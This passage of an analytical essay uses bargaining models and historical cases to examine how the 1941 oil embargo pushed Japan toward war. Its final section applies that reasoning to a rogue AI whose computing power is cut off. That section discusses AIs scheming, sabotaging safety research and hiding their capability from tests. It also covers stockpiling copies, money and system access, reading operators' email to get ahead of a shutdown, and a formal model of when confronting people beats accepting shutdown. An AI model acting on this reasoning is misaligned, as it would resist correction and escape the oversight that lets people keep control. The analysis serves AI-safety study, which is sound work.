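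The occupation also gave Japan the bases its planners had said they needed for a landing in Malaya. Marshall's evidence suggests that Washington would have been ready to fight if Japan had then moved against Malaya or the Indies. Japan would also have had more oil in reserve by then. Doing nothing would therefore probably have postponed the crisis without removing its cause.

The delay would have hurt China, because Japanese forces in Indochina threatened the Burma Road, and Chiang was soon sending Washington alarmed cables about the threat. Britain would have gained some time to reinforce Singapore, but a better-supplied Japan would have remained in range of the base, with no sign that the United States would resist the next advance.

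### Oil at pre-war quantities

Roosevelt approved a quota of this kind on 31 July, but historians dispute whether he meant Japan to receive the oil. Record thinks Roosevelt did, and that he wanted to keep the freeze as a noose around Japan's neck and "give it a jerk now and then".

With a working quota, fuel would not have forced a decision in 1941. Suppose that American and Dutch sales, with Japan's own production, had supplied about 25 million barrels a year, Japan's peacetime consumption. If Japan had used roughly 33 million barrels a year, the rate the Planning Board probably assumed for the first year of war, it would have drawn 8 million a year from its stocks. Those stocks, about 50 million barrels, would have lasted six years. With half the peacetime supply, they would have lasted about two and a half.

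For continued oil sales to avert war, the United States would also have had to release dollars or buy silk so that Japan could pay, and the Dutch would have had to sell too. Tokyo would have had to accept a supply that Washington could reduce at any time. Record doubts that Japanese leaders could have accepted continued dependence on American goodwill, although they had put up with it until July. Roosevelt would have had to defend the sales to a hostile public and to cabinet members who thought them a national disgrace.

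Without the embargo, China would have gone on facing an army supplied with American fuel. Hull told the Japanese ambassadors in November that the oil Japan bought that spring had not gone to normal civilian use. Britain would still have had to worry about Japanese forces in southern Indochina, and a lasting peace in the Pacific might have left it waiting much longer for the Americans to enter the war. Record argues that after the fall of France, Britain's survival depended on the Americans and Soviets joining the war, and Japan's attack brought the Americans in.

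Even so, the quota was probably the alternative most likely to keep the peace through the winter. It would have removed the fuel deadline without requiring the two governments to settle the war in China first.

### The truce draft of November 1941

In November Washington considered letting Japan have a little oil for three months. The State Department had been looking since early that month for a temporary arrangement, or modus vivendi, that would keep the talks going and give the army and navy time to prepare. The U.S. Department of State's *Draft of Proposed "Modus Vivendi" With Japan*, written on 22 November, would have lifted the freeze entirely and left only the export controls in place. By 25 November officials had made the offer much smaller:

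- Neither country would advance by force in Southeast Asia, Northeast Asia or the Pacific.
- Japan would leave southern Indochina and cut its forces in the whole colony to their number on 26 July.
- The United States would admit Japanese goods, at least two-thirds of them raw silk by value, and Japan could spend the proceeds on permitted American exports.
- Those exports would include food, medicines, 600,000 dollars' worth of raw cotton a month, and petroleum for civilian needs, in amounts to be settled after consulting the British and Dutch.

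The American army wanted a truce. General Gerow of its War Plans Division, commenting on an earlier outline, wrote that reaching one was "of grave importance" to the war effort in Europe. Australia's minister in Washington, Casey (1941), also favoured a truce, and told his government in *Cablegram 1021* that Japan could evade the terms but any agreement would gain time, if only because Japanese tankers would need a month to fetch the oil. The Dutch said they would support the proposal.

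The British were cooler toward the draft. Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, left the decision to Hull but suggested demanding more, offering less and leaving out oil altogether. Churchill asked Roosevelt whether Chiang was not being given "a very thin diet". Chiang cabled that even reports of the Americans relaxing the pressure would badly shake his troops' morale, and that the Chinese army would collapse if they did so. His cable exasperated Hull, because the draft would have removed the threat to the Burma Road that Chiang had been complaining about.

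On the morning of 26 November, Hull told the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that he had almost decided to drop the truce proposal. Stimson then told Roosevelt that a Japanese expedition was sailing south from Shanghai. By Stimson's account, Roosevelt "fairly blew up" and took the news as proof of bad faith. Yet Stimson signed a memorandum the same day stating that military intelligence considered the expedition a more or less normal movement, which Japan had already announced to the French government at Vichy. That afternoon Hull gave the Japanese only the general settlement terms of the Hull note. He later testified that offering the truce was not worth the risk to Chinese morale because Japan was so unlikely to accept it.

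Russett thinks Washington should have offered its draft, which he says closely resembled Plan B. The two share some terms. In the *Draft Proposal Handed by the Japanese Ambassador* (1941), Japan also promised not to advance and offered to move its troops out of southern Indochina. But the two sides were far apart on oil. On 26 November Togo told Nomura to ask for 4 million tons a year from the United States alone, which is about 28 million barrels and more than Japan's total peacetime consumption. The American draft offered oil only for civilian use, and Japan had little civilian use left. The draft also left American aid to Chiang in place, which Togo would not accept.

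For the truce to bring peace, Tokyo would have had to give way on both points and accept the risk of waiting. The three-month truce would have lasted until the end of February, and Japan's planners believed that a war begun in March would fail for lack of oil. Unless renewal was certain, signing meant giving up what they saw as their last good chance to fight. Stimson saw no chance that Japan would accept, and Hull thought the chance was less than one in three.

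Tokyo would probably not have accepted the truce, but it might have made a counter-offer instead of refusing outright. The truce would have given Togo and Kaya, who seem to have preferred waiting to war, an offer to defend in the Liaison Conference. Even a few weeks' delay could have mattered, because by mid-December Germany had failed to take Moscow and its victory looked much less certain.

The truce would have let Japan keep fighting in China, though not attack it from Indochina. Chiang had strong reason to exaggerate the damage, since he depended on American hostility to Japan. Russett thinks that China could probably have held out for years with American and Soviet aid, and that a breathing space would have served it better. For Britain, the direct drawback was that Japan would get a small amount of oil, in return for three months without Japanese forces in southern Indochina. Churchill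 worried more that the truce might lead China to collapse, which would greatly increase the danger to Britain and the United States.

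## When a cutoff makes an early attack worthwhile

Any government facing a cutoff can attack now, yield, or wait and hope that the supply comes back. The American truce draft would have given Japan's leaders a similar choice. A simple model of this choice shows why the same kind of pressure leads one government to attack and another to yield.

### Attack, yield or wait

A target that attacks now has some chance of winning, but it suffers the damage of war whether it wins or loses. If it yields, it gets a poor but certain outcome. If it waits, the sender (the country imposing the sanction) may relent, or events elsewhere may end the cutoff. If neither happens, the target must still choose between yielding and attacking, and it will be weaker than it is now.

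Let V be the value of victory, with defeat worth zero, and let c be the cost of war. The chance of victory is p₁ now and p₂ after waiting. Yielding is worth Y, relief from the cutoff is worth R, and q is the chance that relief comes in time.

- Attacking now is worth p₁V − c.
- Yielding is worth Y.
- Waiting is worth qR + (1 − q)M, where M is whichever is larger, Y or p₂V − c.

If relief is worth more than M, attacking now beats waiting when q is below (p₁V − c − M) / (R − M).

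The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates for Japan. Suppose that victory is worth 100 to the target and defeat 0, that war subtracts 20 whatever the outcome, that yielding is worth 15, and that relief is worth 60. The target has a 40 per cent chance of victory if it attacks now and a 25 per cent chance if it attacks in six months. Attacking now is therefore worth 40 − 20 = 20, and attacking later is worth 25 − 20 = 5. Because yielding is worth more than attacking later, a target that waited and got no relief would yield. If q is the chance of relief, waiting is worth 60q + 15(1 − q), so attacking now is better when q is below one ninth.

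Small changes to the example can reverse the result:

| Version of the example | Attack now | Yield | Wait | Attack is best if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 20 | 15 | 15 + 45q | q is below 1/9 |
| Chance of victory stays at 40 per cent | 20 | 15 | 20 + 40q | never, if relief is possible |
| Cutoff lowers the chance to 20 per cent at once | 0 | 15 | 15 + 45q | never |
| Yielding is worth 25 | 20 | 25 | 25 + 35q | never |
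| Six months under the cutoff cost the target 10 | 20 | 15 | 5 + 45q | q is below 1/3 |

If the target's chance of victory stayed at 40 per cent, it could wait six months for relief and still attack with the same chance of winning. The attack is urgent because the target expects that chance to fall to 25 per cent.

Whether a cutoff deters an attack therefore depends on how quickly it takes effect. If it immediately lowered the target's chance of victory to 20 per cent, an attack would be worth nothing and yielding would be clearly better. At 35 per cent, attacking and yielding are equally good. If the chance of victory drops below that before the target can act, the cutoff works as the sender intends, but if it drops only later, the target has a reason to attack in the meantime. Japan had such a reason because its oil reserve meant the fleet could still fight in December 1941, but it expected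 the fleet to run short of fuel if it waited.

A sender could also raise the value of yielding or make relief more likely. Either would give the target an exit, meaning a course short of war that it finds bearable and believes will end the cutoff. The target acts on its own estimate of q, so a sender that privately plans to lift the cutoff in a few months gets no benefit from the plan unless it convinces the target.

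The model treats the target as a single decision-maker with one set of estimates, which Japan was not. It also makes the outcome look more predictable than it is. If an outsider put the target's chance of victory at 34 per cent and the target put it at 40, the outsider would expect the target never to attack. That six-point difference is well within the error of most military forecasts.

### Deals that one side cannot trust

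War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that such settlements exist under very broad conditions and gives two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. States may hide what they know about their strength and resolve, or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it.

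Suppose the two sides can divide the 100 in the example, and that the sender would also lose 20 by fighting, whether or not it won. The target would accept any deal worth more than the 20 it expects from attacking now. The sender puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent, so war is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to it, and it would accept any deal that left the target with less than 60. Any division that gives the target between 20 and 60 is therefore better for both sides than war. Yielding would give the target only 15, so the sender could avoid war by offering slightly more than 20.

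But a better offer may not prevent an attack. Suppose the sender offers 30. In six months, war will be worth only 5 to the target, so the sender could then reopen the deal and leave the target with just over 5. If the target expects this, it will attack now, while war is worth 20, even though both sides would have preferred a lasting deal at 30. The value of 15 for yielding also depends on the sender keeping its word. Fearon traces preventive war to this lack of trust rather than to the growth of a rival's power itself.

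Fearon also works out when the advantage of striking first can rule out peace. He gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can safely trust a truce. If p_f is a state's chance of winning when it strikes first and p_s is its chance when it strikes second, no peaceful division can hold by itself when p_f − p_s is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war.

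If each side's losses from fighting equal 20 per cent of the prize, striking first would have to raise the chance of victory by more than 40 percentage points. Few surprise attacks can raise it that much, and Fearon thinks first-strike advantages have made war more likely in only a few cases. A raid like the one on Pearl Harbor is easier to explain by the attacker's expected decline than by surprise alone. Expected decline gave Japan a reason to fight at all, though surprise made the opening campaign look more promising.

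### What the other side cannot see

Hidden information can cause a war even if both governments would keep a deal. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Japan was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russian leaders offered little because they were sure that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. The Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty, provided the attack began immediately.

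Japanese leaders could not use this knowledge to get better terms. The Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

A sender can make the same mistake about a cutoff. In the example, a sender that thought the target's chance of victory had already fallen to 20 per cent would expect it to yield, because an attack would seem worth nothing. But the target might attack, knowing that its chance was still 40 per cent. A sender can easily mistake a slow cutoff for a fast one in this way if it does not know how large the target's reserves are. Washington had only rough estimates of Japan's oil stocks.

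Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), argue that power shifts are dangerous when they are hidden. A shift in power often results from a decision, such as a decision to build nuclear weapons. A state has little reason to start such a programme if a rival could see it and would find it worthwhile to attack before it was finished. But if the state might be able to hide the programme, it may be tempted to try, and the rival may attack on suspicion. The rival can be wrong, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

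This argument fits 1941 only partly. The American naval programme was public, and Japan's high command planned around it. Japan could not stop the programme by threatening war, presumably because the United States was also arming against Germany and did not expect Japan to attack it directly. Japan's plans and reserves were hidden, as were Washington's real terms for resuming trade, including what it wanted done about Manchuria.

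In his Emory University dissertation, Philipp Fuerst takes a more hopeful view, using a formal model to argue that scholars overrate the danger of power shifts. A rising state wants to avoid being attacked before it has finished rising, so it has a strong incentive to reassure its rival. In his model, reassurance is common and usually works. It is probably harder during a cutoff, because the sender is deliberately weakening the target and wants it to feel the pressure. The sender can still limit its demands, but this will reassure the target only if it believes the sender will not add new ones later.

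### Gambling to avoid a loss

In the model so far, the target cares only about average outcomes. People facing a loss often do not choose this way. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble was worse on average, with an expected loss of 3,200, but 92 per cent chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80 per cent preferred the certain 3,000.

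A cutoff can put leaders in a similar position. Suppose the target measures every outcome against the position it believes it deserves, which is worth 80, the same as a costly victory. Yielding is then a certain loss of 65, while attacking brings either no loss or a loss of 100. If the target weighed losses in proportion to their size, it would attack only if its chance of victory were above 35 per cent. If the pain of a loss grew only with its square root, it would attack at any chance above 19 per cent, even if the cutoff had immediately lowered its chance to 20 per cent.

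The square root is an extreme assumption. With the milder curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, and leaving out their separate adjustment for how people weigh probabilities, the threshold falls only from 35 to about 32 per cent. The threshold also depends on the baseline from which the target measures gains and losses. If that baseline is the 60 it would have with trade restored, victory becomes a gain and defeat a large loss. By the 1992 estimate, losses hurt about 2.25 times as much as equal gains please. The threshold then stays at about 35 per cent, because the target's fear of the larger loss cancels its willingness to gamble.

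Loss aversion can therefore make a country that has been cut off more likely to attack early, but only if it regards something it does not securely hold as already its own. Japan's army saw its position in China this way. Tojo argued that withdrawal would waste four years of sacrifice, treating past losses as a reason to risk more. But Kahneman and Tversky asked individuals about imaginary sums of money, and their findings may not fully apply to a committee deciding on war, whose members also worry about their careers and about mutiny or a coup.

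### When sanctions make war less likely

The danger in the example comes from a target in decline. When the target is rising instead, the sender fears the future and may want to attack early. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) uses a formal model of shifting power to show that sanctions can slow the target's rise and so prevent a war that the sender would otherwise have started.

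Suppose the target's chance of winning a war is 40 per cent today and would reach 60 per cent in a year if trade continued. The sender has a reason to fight this year, before its own odds worsen. A cutoff that kept the target's chance near 40 per cent would remove that reason without giving the target a similar one. But if the cutoff would lower the target's chance to 25 per cent over the year, the target would have the same reason to fight early.

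*Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, a Peace Science Digest summary of the research for general readers, describes the result similarly. In the model, moderate sanctions lower the risk of war. Sanctions that are too weak leave the shift in power in place, while a target facing sanctions that are too severe may arm as fast as it can or attack before they take full effect. The summary calls the study a war game and reports a "drastic decrease" in the probability of conflict, but the decrease is a mathematical result that no one has measured in the real world.

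One case in the study is Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran depended on Western weapons and could not get proper spare parts once the sanctions began. By the end of the war, according to the Peace Science Digest, only 12 of its original 500 helicopters could fly, and it had received 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the fighting. The sanctions clearly weakened Iran's forces, but the case is weaker evidence that moderate pressure avoids provoking a target, because Iran was already fighting Iraq and had little strength left for a second war. Iran also clashed with American forces in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988.

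McCormack and Pascoe conclude that sanctions meant to stop the sender's position from getting worse should be judged against what would have happened without them. It is wrong to call them a failure just because the sender's position did not improve. However, this standard makes success hard to disprove, since a defender of almost any sanction can claim that things would otherwise have been worse.

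In 1941 the Japanese and American governments would have disagreed about which country was rising. In Japan's view, the cutoff sped up a naval decline that its leaders already feared. Washington could answer that Japan would have become much stronger if it had been free to store more oil and then seize the southern area. Both views may have been right, because a country can be falling behind over several years and still have one good opportunity to expand. Severely cutting off such a country is probably riskier than McCormack and Pascoe's favourable case suggests.

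### Threatening a cutoff and carrying it out

A threat to cut off trade if the target attacks makes war less attractive to the target, but the sender can no longer make that threat once it has cut off the trade. Before the cutoff in the example, trade might have been worth about 60 to the target, and an attack worth 20 would have looked foolish. After the cutoff, unless the target expects relief, not attacking is worth only 15, so the attack becomes the better option.

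Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, study a version of this problem with a trade model of Russia and Ukraine. In their model, two countries bargain over a dispute, and each privately knows part of what war would cost it. Each therefore has a reason to misstate its costs, so bargaining sometimes fails even though peace would be better for both. The probability of peace is

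s = (O₁ + O₂)² / η², up to a maximum of 1.

O₁ and O₂ are the consumption each country would lose by going to war, and η measures the uncertainty in the bargaining. Because the formula squares the combined loss, small changes in it have a large effect. If the combined loss is just large enough to make peace certain, a 3 per cent fall in it raises the probability of war from zero to about 6 per cent.

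After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia. By the model's estimate, this reduced the consumption Ukraine would lose in a war by nearly two percentage points but raised the probability of war by more than five percentage points. With less trade to lose, Ukraine had less reason to make concessions. The model also suggests that Western governments could have deterred the 2022 invasion if they had credibly threatened in 2021 to respond to an attack with the sanctions that were in force against Russia by 2024.

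These figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Mayer and colleagues set the uncertainty so that the probability of war in 1995 is exactly zero, and they base the costs of war on what happened after 2022, which no one could have known in advance. The model also largely leaves out leaders who want territory for its own sake. Its central point is still plausible, because sanctions that would follow only from an attack make attacking less worthwhile, while sanctions already in force mostly do not.

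Before July 1941, the threat of losing American oil partly deterred Japan in this way. But the United States never told Japan plainly that occupying southern Indochina would cut off all its oil, so Japan's leaders did not weigh that loss before moving in. After the cutoff, the United States had few economic penalties left to threaten Japan with if it attacked.

### Sanctions and later conflict in the data

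Statistical studies differ in their results on whether sanctions make conflict more likely, partly because they measure different things. Petrescu (2010), in *Rethinking Economic Sanction Success*, studies countries that had already taken part in a militarised dispute, which can be anything from a threat or show of force to fighting. She tests whether sanctions imposed over one dispute made a country less likely to join another within five years.

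Her dispute data come from the Correlates of War project, and her sanctions data come from a collection by Gary Hufbauer and others. The analysis starts in 1914, and each observation is one country in one dispute. She uses a probit model, a standard method for estimating how factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The other factors include how democratic the country was, the size of its armed forces, its earlier disputes, and how violent the first dispute became.

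Petrescu finds that sanctions by a large country or a large coalition reduced the probability of a new dispute by 8 per cent, a modest change in a sample where the average probability was 76 per cent. The effect appeared only when the sender's economy was at least a hundred times the size of the target's. Large falls in trade or aid that no government had announced as a sanction made no difference, which suggests that targets responded more to the public signal than to the economic loss.

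The result is weak evidence about a case like Japan's. The American economy in 1941 was several times the size of Japan's, far less than a hundred times. Petrescu also counts any new dispute, not just attacks on the sender. She treats a later dispute as new only if it shares fewer than two countries with the first, so a renewed fight between the same two opponents does not count. Only thirty countries in her sample were under sanctions because of a dispute, which leaves few cases for estimating the effect of severe sanctions.

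The pattern in her opening example could easily have another explanation. India and Pakistan took part in fewer disputes in the five years after their 1971 war, which brought American sanctions, than in the five years before it. After a 1982 dispute that brought no sanctions, they took part in more. But Pakistan also lost its eastern half in the 1971 war, when it became Bangladesh, and this changed the balance between the two countries far more than the sanctions did.

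Cooper Drury and Johann Park looked specifically at disputes between a country imposing sanctions and its target. Petrescu reports that their 2004 paper found sanctions tended to accompany militarised disputes rather than replace them. The two findings can both be true, because a sanctioned country might be less willing to quarrel with others in general but more likely to clash with the country that sanctioned it.

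It is hard to tell how much of that second pattern the sanctions cause. Governments impose sanctions on countries they already expect trouble from, so sanctions and fighting would often occur together even if sanctions had no effect. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Drezner (1998) argues, with statistical support, that governments are more willing to use economic coercion when they expect frequent conflict with the target, even though targets that expect frequent conflict make fewer concessions, presumably because anything they give up will weaken them in the next dispute.

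Other gaps in the data bias the result in different directions. When a threat of sanctions works, the sender doesn't impose them, so a count of imposed sanctions leaves out many successes. Senders may also avoid sanctioning the targets they think most likely to attack, as Washington avoided cutting off Japan's oil from 1939 to July 1941. That would make sanctions look safer than they are. Di Lonardo and Tyson consider such selection problems so serious that they use a formal model instead in *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions*. In their model, sanctions can either strengthen or replace the threat of military force, depending on the circumstances. The model avoids the selection problem but cannot show how often each circumstance occurs.

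The statistics are probably less useful than they appear for judging a complete cutoff of a vital resource. Most sanctions are much milder than the one Japan faced, and the studies do not record the size of the target's reserves or whether its leaders expected relief. If the model is right, these details decide whether a target attacks, so individual cases may be a better guide.

### Italy, Germany and Cuba

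After Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in October 1935, the League of Nations restricted its trade and credit but never cut off its oil. Petrescu quotes the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, as saying that "the object of an oil sanction was to stop war". But Mussolini signalled that he would treat one as an act of war, and Britain and France feared an attack on the British fleet in the Mediterranean. They also doubted that an embargo would work, because the United States was not a League member and American companies could have kept selling oil to Italy. Italy took the Abyssinian capital in May 1936, and the League soon lifted its sanctions. By the model's logic, attacking Britain would have been a poor choice for Italy, which was much weaker at sea and had little prospect of capturing enough oil to replace its imports. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that an oil sanction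 would have forced him to leave Abyssinia within a week. He may have been exaggerating, but an oil embargo would probably have weakened Italy quickly enough to make yielding more attractive than a wider war.

Germany's decision of January 1917 is closer to Japan's. The British blockade had reduced its supplies of food and raw materials for more than two years, and many Germans went hungry that winter. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, calculated that submarines could force Britain to make peace within five months by sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month. This meant sinking neutral ships without warning, which would probably bring the United States into the war, but he expected Britain to give in before American troops could make a difference. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave way after long resisting the plan. The campaign began on 1 February,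 and the United States declared war on 6 April. The submarines exceeded the monthly target for a time, but Britain rationed food, organised convoys and kept fighting. Like Suzuki's oil tables, Holtzendorff's calculation looked exact but depended on guesses about how the enemy would respond. Unlike Japan, Germany was already at war with the country blockading it, so it was choosing whether to widen that war. The blockade had also worked slowly, so Germany was still strong enough to take the risk, while its leaders expected it to grow weaker.

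The American oil blockade of Cuba in 2026 has so far caused hardship but no attack. Venezuela and Mexico, which had supplied three-quarters of the island's imported crude, both stopped deliveries in January, according to *El grifo de Rubio*, a Spanish-language opinion column drawing on The Wall Street Journal. From then until mid-November, only one tanker arrived from a country other than the United States. Axios' *U.S. eyes attack-drone threat from Cuba* (2026) reported in May that Cuba had more than 300 military drones and had discussed using them against American targets, but that US officials did not think it was actively planning an attack. The blockade is weakening Cuba, but an early attack would gain it very little because it has almost no chance of winning a war with the United States. Yielding is also unattractive to its leaders, because Washington has asked for President Miguel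 Díaz-Canel to leave office. Partial concessions have not brought relief either. *Cuban official says talks with the US are at a standstill* (Rodríguez, 2026) reported that Cuba's foreign minister complained in June that the United States had answered new free-market reforms with more sanctions. Waiting is easier because some fuel still gets in. The Rio Times' *US Fuel Sales to Cuba Fall 39% in September* (2026) puts American fuel sales to the island at about 2.8 million barrels from January to September. Only private buyers may legally receive this fuel, though some reportedly reaches the state. The greater danger may be that Cuba's leaders would attack preemptively if they came to believe an American invasion was about to begin.

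## Whether a rogue AI would attack earlier if its computing power were cut

A rogue AI, one that pursues its own aims against its operators' wishes and outside their control, could face the same choice as Japan between attacking, yielding and waiting. Computing power would take the place of oil, because an AI needs chips, data centres and electricity to run, copy itself or improve. No one has fought a war against an AI, so the argument depends on formal models and comparison with cases like Japan's.

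These models describe an AI as wanting or expecting things, but this need not mean that it has feelings. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does.

### Why a growing AI would wait

An AI that gains computing power every month has a better chance of defeating people next year than today. If it behaves well in the meantime, people will go on supplying it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) summarises the usual form of this argument, in which systems smarter than people have an incentive to hide their real objectives until nobody can interfere.

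A cutoff can give a rogue AI a reason to attack sooner rather than wait. If the AI expects to get no more computing power, its chance of success may stop rising, and if it expects to lose what it already has, that chance will soon fall. In the second case, its position resembles Japan's in the autumn of 1941, when Japan was weaker than its enemies but stronger than it expected to be a year later.

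Expecting to grow weaker does not make an attack worthwhile if the attack has almost no chance of succeeding. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* illustrates this with a fictional AI, CoCo-Q, which works for an AI company in 2028 and secretly wants power. It finds security flaws in its data centre, but none gives it a good enough chance of winning to justify the risk of getting caught. It sabotages some safety research but never tries to take over, though its more capable successor later does. Redwood Research counts an AI as "early" if it has no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. A cutoff would probably not provoke an AI that weak to attack unless it thought it had nothing to lose.

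### What an AI could hold in reserve

An AI cannot store computing time the way Japan stored oil. A chip cannot run faster later to make up for time it spent idle, and when a data centre loses power, every program running there stops.

But an AI could use its computing power in advance to obtain things that would last longer.

| Held before the cutoff | Use afterwards | How people could remove it |
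|---|---|---|
| Copies on other machines | Can keep running if those machines have power and suitable chips | Find the machines and switch them off |
| Money | Rents computing power or pays people for help | Freeze the accounts and warn sellers |
| Access to other organisations' systems | Gives it machines to use or targets to damage | Change passwords and repair the flaws |
| Finished plans and software | Save work, but need a machine or a person to carry them out | Difficult once copies have spread |
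| Unused computing time | None | Nothing to remove |

A rogue AI's closest equivalent to Japan's stored oil would be copies of itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) claims that a superintelligent AI could easily spread copies of itself through the internet, as computer viruses do now. That comparison probably makes it sound too easy, because a virus is a small program that runs on ordinary computers, while the most capable AI models need many specialised chips. A copy saved on a disk preserves the AI but cannot do anything until it is running on enough hardware.

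A rogue AI's money would have the same weakness as Japan's frozen dollars. A bank could freeze its account, and even an AI with digital currency would need someone willing to sell it computing power.

People might also misjudge how large these reserves were, as Washington could have done with Japan's oil. An AI might hide its strength to avoid being halted. In Mohseni's model, people would halt any AI they recognised as highly capable. If such AIs are not too common, they all hide their capability whenever they would lose less by hiding than they expect to gain by continuing. For example, if continuing were worth 100 and tests caught a fifth of those hiding, an AI would hide as long as it lost less than 80 by doing so. This holds even for an AI whose aims match people's, if it values continuing. People could therefore learn little from a low test score about what the AI could do after a cutoff.

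### Targets, exits and the expected future

Japan had oil fields to capture and an American fleet to disable. The equivalents for an AI would be data centres to take over and the people or systems able to switch it off. An AI might seize computers undamaged, whereas Japan had to repair wells that the Dutch had sabotaged. But Japan had troops to hold the wells, and an AI that hijacked a data centre would keep it only until the owners noticed and cut the power, unless it could hide, threaten them or defend the building. Keeping the machines working for years would also require technicians, spare parts and electricity. Having a target worth attacking is probably the hardest of the 1941 conditions for an AI without robots or human allies to meet.

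Yielding could be worse for an AI than it was for Japan. Japan would have lost its position in China but survived as a country. If people plan to delete an AI or retrain it to have different aims, yielding may leave it with nothing it values. How bad this is depends on what the AI wants. Redwood Research gives examples of aims that people could satisfy with fairly few resources, such as an AI's own well-being or a cause like animal welfare. An AI that wanted as much of the world's resources as possible would find most offers inadequate, though it might still accept one if its chance of winning was tiny.

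The AI would also have difficulty asking for terms, because asking may reveal that it is misaligned, and people could use this against it. Tokyo could make an offer without revealing anything new about whose side it was on. *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais* discusses having even well-behaved AIs negotiate as if they were misaligned, so that negotiating would not reveal which AIs actually are. Without an arrangement like this, an AI might never learn that a deal was available.

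Finally, an AI might expect its position to get worse, as Japan's leaders did, if people were closing its accounts and repairing the flaws it relied on. Unlike Japan, though, it might be followed by a later AI with the same aims, and if it expected such a successor, it could leave the attack to it. Redwood Research considers this uncertain, since a new training process could produce quite different aims, and the prospect would not matter to an AI that cared only about itself. An AI that was cut off could still hope for a successor if companies went on building others, but not if all development stopped.

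### Immediate, slow and leaky cutoffs

If people could switch off every machine the AI ran on at once, it would have no time to attack. Even a partial shutdown might reduce its chance of success so far that an attack no longer made sense. But people would need to know where the AI was running and act before it learned of the plan. A rogue AI with access to its operators' email could learn of a shutdown while they were still discussing it, which might give it time to attack first. Officials in Tokyo had read newspaper reports of a possible freeze two days before Roosevelt ordered it.

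A slow cutoff is closer to what happened to Japan. People might stop selling the AI new chips while leaving it the old ones, or let its contracts with data centres expire one by one. The AI could then estimate when it would become too weak to attack successfully, and use the time before then to prepare.

If some suppliers keep selling computing power despite a cutoff, the AI has less reason to attack early because it does not expect to run out. But it can also keep growing or spreading copies, so people may later face a stronger opponent that knows they are trying to stop it. The worst case is probably a cutoff that is incomplete at first but that the AI expects to become complete, because the AI can then build up a reserve and has a reason to attack before supplies end.

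### Goldstein's analysis of war between AI and people

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining theory to AI systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as people. He leaves out much weaker systems, which pose little danger, and much stronger ones, which would have no reason to bargain.

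If two sides disagree about who would win a war, there may be no deal that both prefer to fighting. In one of his examples, war destroys 20 per cent of the resources in dispute. If each side believed it had a 70 per cent chance of winning the rest, each would expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent of the total, from war. Together they would demand 112 per cent, so no division could satisfy both.

Goldstein thinks that people and AIs are unusually likely to disagree in this way. Tests of AI ability can't be converted into odds of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars between people and AIs to learn from. Some weapons that harm people, such as biological ones, may not affect a computer program. He also expects some people to assume that an AI will always be docile, and so to treat their own victory as certain. Officials who believed this would see no danger in cutting off an AI's computing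 power slowly.

His second concern is that AI systems may become much stronger as they gain data and computing power or learn to improve themselves, and people could not trust an AI to keep a bargain made today once it was stronger. In this account, people are the declining side, so they are the ones with a reason to attack preventively, and the AI might strike first because it expects them to. A cutoff could reverse these roles by making the AI the declining side.

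Goldstein discusses disputes over whether an AI may improve itself and whether people may keep a switch to turn it off. Both closely resemble a dispute over computing power. Any agreement on either would change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be less able to hold people to what they had promised in return. The same would be true if it gave up half of its chips, so a gradual reduction might be hard to negotiate even if both sides preferred it to fighting.

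One of Goldstein's remedies is to limit the growth of AI capabilities. This fits McCormack and Pascoe's finding that sanctions can keep the peace by slowing a rising power. A limit on growth is safer than a cut because it does not make the AI weaker than it already is. It could still provoke an attack by an AI that had a fair chance of winning and was waiting only because it expected its chances to improve.

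He also worries that a small conflict would be hard to keep small. Countries at war sometimes spare each other's cities or civilians because each has its own to protect. An AI may have neither, and its data centres may be inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing the people living nearby.

Goldstein gives good reasons why bargaining could fail but does not estimate how often it would. Uncertainty about who would win could also make both sides more cautious. He recognises that this uncertainty causes war only if the two sides reach different estimates of their chances.

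### A formal model of an AI facing shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would do better by seizing control than by continuing to work under people who might switch it off. The model has four variables:

- r is the reward the AI gets for each period in which it operates.
- γ (gamma) is its patience, between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward in the next period is worth 99 per cent as much as one now.
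- p is the chance that people shut it down in any period. (In the earlier decision model, p₁ and p₂ were chances of victory.)
- C is the one-off cost of confronting people.

If the AI cooperates, it collects rewards until somebody shuts it down, which is worth r / (1 − γ(1 − p)). If it confronts people, it pays C, misses one period's reward and then operates for ever, which is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C. With r set to 1, it gains by confronting people when

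C < γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

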